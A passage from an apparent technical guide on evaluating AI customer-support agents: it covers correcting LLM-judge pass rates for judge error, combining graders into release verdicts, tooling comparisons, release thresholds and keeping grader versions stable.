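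The correction is small because many of the errors cancel out. In 1,000 conversations, the judge passes about 73 bad ones and fails about 41 good ones. The same judge would report a pass rate of 0.675 for a worse agent whose true rate is 0.50, and 0.95 for a flawless agent. It also shrinks the differences between agents, so a true gain of 10 points shows up as 5.5.

A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Its observed pass rate is always 1, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero and gives no answer. That is reasonable, because the judge's verdicts contain no information about the agent. The denominator is also zero for a judge that passes 80 percent of good conversations and 80 percent of bad ones.

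### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine this uncertainty with that of the observed pass rate. If the judge scored $n$ conversations and people labelled a separate set with $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

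$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{s_0(1-s_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{m_1}}{(s_1+s_0-1)^2}.$$

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this value on either side of the estimate. With 1,000 judged conversations and 100 labels of each kind, it runs from 0.74 to 0.90. An adjustment that Lee and colleagues use for small samples widens it to between 0.74 and 0.92. An interval calculated as if the judge were perfect would be narrower, from 0.83 to 0.87, but would exclude the corrected estimate of 0.82.

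Scoring more conversations with the judge would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten labels of each kind, then using the judge's error rates on those to decide how to split the rest. For the shop's judge, their formula gives about 67 bad conversations and 133 good ones. This split narrows the interval only slightly, from about ±8.2 points to ±7.8 before the small-sample adjustment.

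For the conversations that its staff sampled, the shop can do better still by ignoring the correction and using the weighted labels in the first table, which give a pass rate of 81 percent with a margin of about 5 points. The correction becomes useful when the judge scores later batches that nobody has labelled.

Lee and colleagues compared the corrected pass rate with an estimate from labels alone, using the same number of labels for each. If a judge is right on 90 percent of both good and bad conversations and can score an unlimited number of them, the corrected rate is more precise only when the true pass rate is between about 17 and 83 percent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, was accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

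### When the correction fails

The formula can give impossible results if people have labelled too few bad answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the specificity for one film catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

A small denominator also makes the corrected rate unreliable, even with plenty of labels, because the formula divides every error in the numerator by it. An unnoticed shift of 5 points in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by about 9 points when the denominator is 0.55, and by 50 points when it is 0.10. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the denominator, under the name Youden's J, before trusting any corrected rate.

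Such shifts occur when the mix of conversations changes. The correction still works if the agent produces more or fewer bad conversations, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But those rates are averages over different kinds of fault. Suppose the shop's judge catches 90 percent of openly rude messages and 30 percent of subtle reproaches, and the bad conversations are evenly divided between the two. Its specificity is then 0.60. An update to the agent removes the rude messages but leaves the reproaches, which occur in 9 percent of conversations. The true pass rate is now 91 percent, and the judge passes about 93 percent. The old correction raises that figure to 96 percent, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure.

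Judges' errors are especially likely to distort comparisons between agents. When Li used the judges' error rates on one τ-bench agent to correct their scores for the other, all 16 comparisons became less accurate. The average error was 28 points on airline tasks and 46 on retail tasks. Part of the reason was that Claude tends to send text alongside tool calls, as the AgentPex study also found. The judge GPT-6 Sol cited the rule against this in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The benchmark doesn't check this rule, so a company that cares about it might agree with the judge on some of these runs.

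Fiedler found a similar failure on biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

Many teams rescore an old set of labelled conversations to check that a judge is still reliable. This shows whether the judge has changed, but not whether it makes new errors when grading a new version of the agent. The shop therefore needs fresh labels when its agent changes, even if the judge stays the same.

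To compare two versions of an agent, people can label both versions' attempts at the same tasks. In Li's simulations with coding agents, the difference estimated from labels for 80 tasks had an interval 14.9 points wide on average. Adding the judge's verdicts, using a method that learns from the labels how much weight to give those verdicts, narrowed the interval to 14.2 points.

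## Combining the checks into one verdict

A run can pass some of the shop's checks and fail others. In run B, the agent refunds the right amount in the right tone but verifies the customer too late. To decide whether an agent is ready, the shop needs a rule that combines the results into one verdict. Anthropic lists three options: a weighted score that has to reach a threshold, a binary rule that requires every grader to pass, and a hybrid of the two.

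### Three rules for the same four runs

Suppose the shop gives the database check a weight of 4 and the checks on the refund's arguments, the identity rule and tone a weight of 2 each. The first three checks return 1 or 0. The tone score is the share of the three tone criteria that the closing message meets, which is 1/3 for Run D. In the hybrid rule below, the three code checks are gates, and runs that pass all three also receive a tone score.

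| Rule | Run A: correct | Run B: identity verified late | Run C: 48 dollars | Run D: blames customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, pass mark 0.75 | 1.00, pass | 0.80, **pass** | 0.40, fail | 0.87, **pass** |
| All checks required | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Gates, then a tone score | pass, tone 1.00 | fail | fail | pass, tone 0.33 |

The weighted average passes Run B because the correct refund and the friendly message make up for paying an unverified customer. A larger weight for the identity rule would help, but only up to a point. If a run fails one check completely and passes the rest, its score is

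$$S = 1 - \frac{w}{W},$$

where $w$ is the weight of the failed check and $W$ the sum of all weights. With a pass mark of 0.75, the run fails only if the check has more than a quarter of the total weight. At most three checks can each have more than a quarter, so a shop with four rules that an agent must never break can't enforce them all this way.

The same thing can happen with a product's default settings. In Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)*, an LLM judge scores each criterion from 1 to 5, and the software takes the weighted average, divides it by 5 and passes any run that scores at least 0.5. The example is a restaurant-booking agent with six criteria, whose weights add up to 31. Enforcing the restaurant's rules has a weight of 5. If the agent books a table for 12 although the limit is 8, and gets a 1 for that criterion and a 5 for every other, its score is

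$$\frac{26 \times 5 + 5 \times 1}{31 \times 5} = \frac{135}{155} \approx 0.87.$$

In Microsoft's worked example of this mistake, the run fails with a score of 0.35, but only because the judge also marks down the other criteria. Scores of 1 for both rules and tool use, with full marks elsewhere, would still give 0.72. Tone has even less influence. It is part of a communication criterion with a weight of 2, so the rudest possible message lowers the total by about 0.05. The judge may also mark a criterion as not applicable, which removes it from the average. If it mistakenly did this for the restaurant's rules, the forbidden booking could score 1.0.

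Averages are better for measuring progress. Anthropic recommends partial credit because a support agent that understands the problem and verifies the customer, but never issues the refund, is better than one that fails immediately. OpenAI's *Graders* gives similar advice for training, where a gradual score shows which changes help. Its example averages an exact check of an email address with a similarity score for a name, so an answer with the wrong address can still get up to 0.5. The shop's developers could track a weighted average weekly without using it to decide on a release.

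### When the tone check is a gate

Requiring every check catches Runs B, C and D, but it also makes the tone judge a gate. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 10 percent of good runs. A flawless agent then passes a single trial 90 percent of the time, and passes all four independent trials of a task only

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

of the time. For a flawless agent to reach a pass^4 of 95 percent, the judge could wrongly fail at most 1.3 percent of good runs. The shop's own judge, which wrongly fails about 5 percent, would give 81 percent.

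A judge's errors on four trials of one task may not be independent. If it misclassifies the question "On what day did you open the parcel?" as blame, and the task always requires that question, all four trials fail. If every error were like this, pass^4 would be 90 percent, but the same tasks would fail each time, which would look like a fault in the agent.

Some tools ask the judge several times and take a majority vote, with five votes in ADK's examples. Voting helps much less with borderline messages than with clear ones. In a Microsoft study reported in *Evaluating AI Agents* (kaiqi, 2026), five models each scored the same input 100 times for how well the agent had resolved the user's intent. GPT-4.1 gave it a 3 in 40 runs and a 4 in 60, even at the temperature setting meant to minimise random variation. With a pass mark of 4, a majority of five such votes would pass the input 68 percent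 of the time, compared with 60 percent for a single vote. If the judge had given a 4 in 90 of 100 runs, the majority would pass it 99 percent of the time.

A broken grader can also fail a good run. OpenAI's model graders return 0 if the judge's output isn't a number, and its code graders return 0 if the code crashes. If such a grader is used as a gate, that 0 fails the run even though the fault is in the test software. The shop should record grader errors separately and rerun those checks. Its tone rubric also allows the answer "unknown", which should send the message to a person instead of failing the run.

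The hybrid rule suits the shop best. It rejects Runs B and C without relying on a judge, as Tool-Veritas does with its state checks. It lets Run D through with a tone score of 0.33, so the shop also needs a rule for low tone scores. The shop could have a person read every message the judge flags for blame and fail the run if that person agrees, so a false alarm would take a minute of that person's time.

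### What to leave to code

A gate needs a grader that rarely fails good runs. Code is a good choice for checking the refund amount and the order of the identity check and payment, because the shop can state both rules exactly. Anthropic recommends code graders where possible and LLM judges where necessary. Microsoft's *Custom evaluators* similarly assigns fixed rules and length limits to code, and tone to a prompted judge.

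The argument for using judges more widely is that some tasks have many good answers. If a customer asks for a lamp for a child's room, the agent could reasonably suggest any of a dozen lamps or first ask about the size of the room. A check against one reference call would fail most of these runs. Anthropic says this is why teams typically have a model judge both whether a conversational agent reached its goal and how it communicated.

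The Microsoft study, which used 600 synthetic conversations about places, routes and weather, supports this for some questions. When rating tool-call accuracy and reply relevance, the leading judges agreed with a panel of seven experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. They did worse at judging whether the agent had resolved the user's intent, partly because they differed over partial credit. The experts gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 89 to 93 percent of the time, but the same score on a five-point scale only 60 to 70 percent.

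The choice therefore depends on whether someone can list the acceptable results in advance. Even for the child's lamp, code can check the conditions that every good answer meets, such as that the lamp is in the catalogue and in stock and that the quoted price matches the database. The judge then only has to decide whether the suggestion suits the request. But where the shop knows the exact answer, it should check for that answer rather than use a loose condition like the 100-dollar cap, which lets Run C through.

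### How current tools divide the work

Most of the tools below offer ready-made checks for tool calls. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* lists nine graders for agents in its Foundry software, several still in preview. OpenAI's *Trace grading* describes a dashboard where users write graders and run them on stored traces. The UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) *Scoring* documents its evaluation software, Inspect. Inspect's ready-made scorers mainly match text or ask a model to grade an answer. In the table, "sequence match" means comparing the agent's calls with a reference list.

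| Tool | Steps | Arguments | Tone | Needs a reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's refund example | required calls, final state, limit on turns | conditions, such as at most 100 dollars | custom rubric | for calls and state |
| OpenAI trace grading (being retired) | custom grader | custom grader | custom grader | depends on the grader |
| Microsoft Foundry | sequence match, or a judge that reads the instructions | judge | custom rubric | for sequence match |
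| Google ADK | sequence match or custom rubric | sequence match or custom rubric | custom rubric | for sequence match |
| LangChain agentevals | sequence match or judge | part of sequence match | custom judge prompt | for sequence match; optional for judge |
| Ragas agent metrics | match in order or in any order | exact or by text similarity | none | for tool calls |
| UK AISI Inspect | custom scorer | custom scorer | model grader with custom instructions | depends on the scorer |

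None of them has a ready-made tone check. Microsoft's rubric generator comes closest, because it writes weighted criteria from the agent's own instructions, and *Build 2026* (Kohlmeier, 2026) lists tone among the things it weighs. The shop would still have to test the generated tone criterion against human labels. Microsoft's suggested starting set for a customer-support agent covers instructions, intent, tool calls and safety, but has no separate tone grader. The instruction grader might flag Run D if the tone instruction is in the system prompt, but the shop would have to read the judge's explanation to learn that tone was the problem.

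The tools also combine scores differently. ADK sets a separate threshold for each criterion, so a good tone score can't make up for a wrong sequence of tool calls. But within its rubric for replies, it averages the yes-or-no answers across all items and turns. With three tone items and five turns, one reply that fails only the item on blame leaves a score of 14/15, or 0.93, which passes the example threshold of 0.8. UK AISI's Inspect can merge several scores into one or keep them all. Keeping them all is safer because the shop can later try another rule for combining them without grading the runs again.

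OpenAI is retiring its evaluation product. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing evaluations were to become read-only on 31 October 2026, and the dashboard and its programming interface were to shut down on 30 November. OpenAI (2026) recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source tool that keeps test cases and grading rules in a file alongside the team's code. OpenAI also warns that text-similarity scores may differ between the two systems, and advises teams to validate any grader they rebuild, especially an LLM judge, before using it to decide whether an agent has become worse.

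### Before release

Before release, the shop controls the customer's request and the starting database, so it can use reference calls and expected final states. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, writing a reference solution for each, and checking that the solution passes every grader. This check matters more with gates, since one faulty gate makes a task impossible to pass. The shop can use Run A as the reference solution and check that the graders catch Runs B, C and D. If a strong agent fails all of many trials, the task is more likely broken than too hard.

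Anthropic separates regression tests from capability tests. Regression tests cover tasks the agent already does well, so it should pass them nearly every time. Capability tests cover tasks that are still difficult for it, so its pass rate should start low. If the two were combined into one score, progress on harder requests could hide a broken refund procedure. Once the agent handles a difficult task reliably, that task can move to the regression set.

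A release threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose the shop runs 50 equally hard tasks once each and requires a pass rate of 90 percent:

| Agent's true pass rate | Chance of clearing 90% with 50 runs | With 200 independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 56% |
| 85% | 22% | about 3% |

Running four trials per task makes the weaker agent much less likely to pass, but the agent whose true rate is exactly 90 percent still misses the threshold almost half the time. The shop can set the threshold slightly below the rate it wants, or compare the new version with the current one on the same tasks. For the identity rule, it can refuse to release an agent that breaks the rule in any trial, because code checks for violations and a failure is easy to confirm.

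### In production

Conversations with real customers have no reference calls or expected final states. In every trace, code can still check whether the agent verified the customer's identity before issuing a refund, and compare the refund amount with the order's price. Judges then assess tone and whatever the database can't confirm. Google Cloud's *Agent evaluation* lists reference-free metrics, such as helpfulness, that can score traces from live traffic.

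Running a judge on every conversation can be expensive, so teams often grade a sample. Kohlmeier describes a Microsoft feature that filters live traces for the most informative ones. Like customer complaints, these traces help find new kinds of fault but don't show how common faults are. If 5 percent of conversations are bad and the filter is five times as likely to pick a bad conversation as a good one, 21 percent of the sample will be bad. Changing the filter could change that percentage even if the agent stayed the same, so the shop needs a random sample to estimate the agent's failure rate.

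Production checks find problems only after customers have run into them, but they cover requests that no test author thought of. Anthropic recommends combining them with user feedback and regularly reading transcripts. Feedback is sparse and tends to come from customers with severe problems, so few people would report a mildly cold message. When the shop finds a real failure, it can remove the customer's personal details, add the correct outcome and put the case into its regression set. Microsoft has a feature that turns traces into test data, but someone still has to decide what the agent should have done.

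### When the grader changes

A score depends on the grader as well as the agent, so the shop should store the judge model, the rubric and the tool schemas with every result. In the Microsoft study, with a pass mark of 4, changing the judge from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.1-mini would have raised the pass rate for the same input from 60 to 96 percent. On a dashboard, that would look like a large improvement in the agent.

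To separate the two effects, the shop can keep the old traces and grade both versions of the agent with both judges. Suppose the pass rates are as follows:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 84% | 92% |
| New agent | 83% | 91% |

A team that replaces the agent and the judge at the same time sees the score rise from 84 to 91 percent. But with either judge, the new agent scores one point lower than the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. If the two judges ranked the agents differently, the team would need human labels for both agents, because a judge's error rates can differ between them.

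A judge can change without anyone at the shop deciding to change it. ADK's examples name the judge as `gemini-flash-latest`, an alias that Google can point to a newer model. A fixed version avoids this, but providers eventually retire it. OpenAI plans to remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and the April 2025 version of o3 from its API on 11 December 2026. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give only about two weeks for previews. The shop should compare the replacement with the old judge while both are still available.

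Rubrics need version numbers too, because even an improvement can break a trend. In the Microsoft study, a revised intent grader matched people's pass-or-fail verdicts 75.7 percent of the time, up from 66.0 percent. People confirmed 90.5 percent of its positive verdicts, up from 61.6, but it found only 62.2 percent of the cases that people marked as positive, down from 83.3. By these figures, the old version gave about 35 percent more positive verdicts than people did, and the new one about 31 percent fewer. For the same conversations, the new version would therefore give roughly half as many positive verdicts as the old one. Microsoft's rubric software lets a team rewrite a criterion's description without changing its identifier, so a chart that follows the identifier could join scores made under two definitions.

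A change to a tool schema can affect both the agent and the grader. Suppose the shop changes the refund amount from dollars to cents. The correct value is now 8400, but an old reference call still contains 84, so the grader fails every correct refund. The new description may also lead the agent to make different mistakes. The shop has to update the reference calls along with the schema, and grade old traces against the schema the agent had at the time.

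Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* describes how PyRIT, a toolkit for testing AI systems for harmful behaviour, keeps track of its graders. PyRIT computes an identifying code from each grader's type, prompts and model details. If someone edits the prompt, the code changes, and PyRIT no longer applies the old accuracy figures to that grader. But a code computed from an alias such as `gemini-flash-latest` would stay the same if the model behind the alias changed. Regularly rescoring a fixed set of saved conversations would help to reveal such a change.
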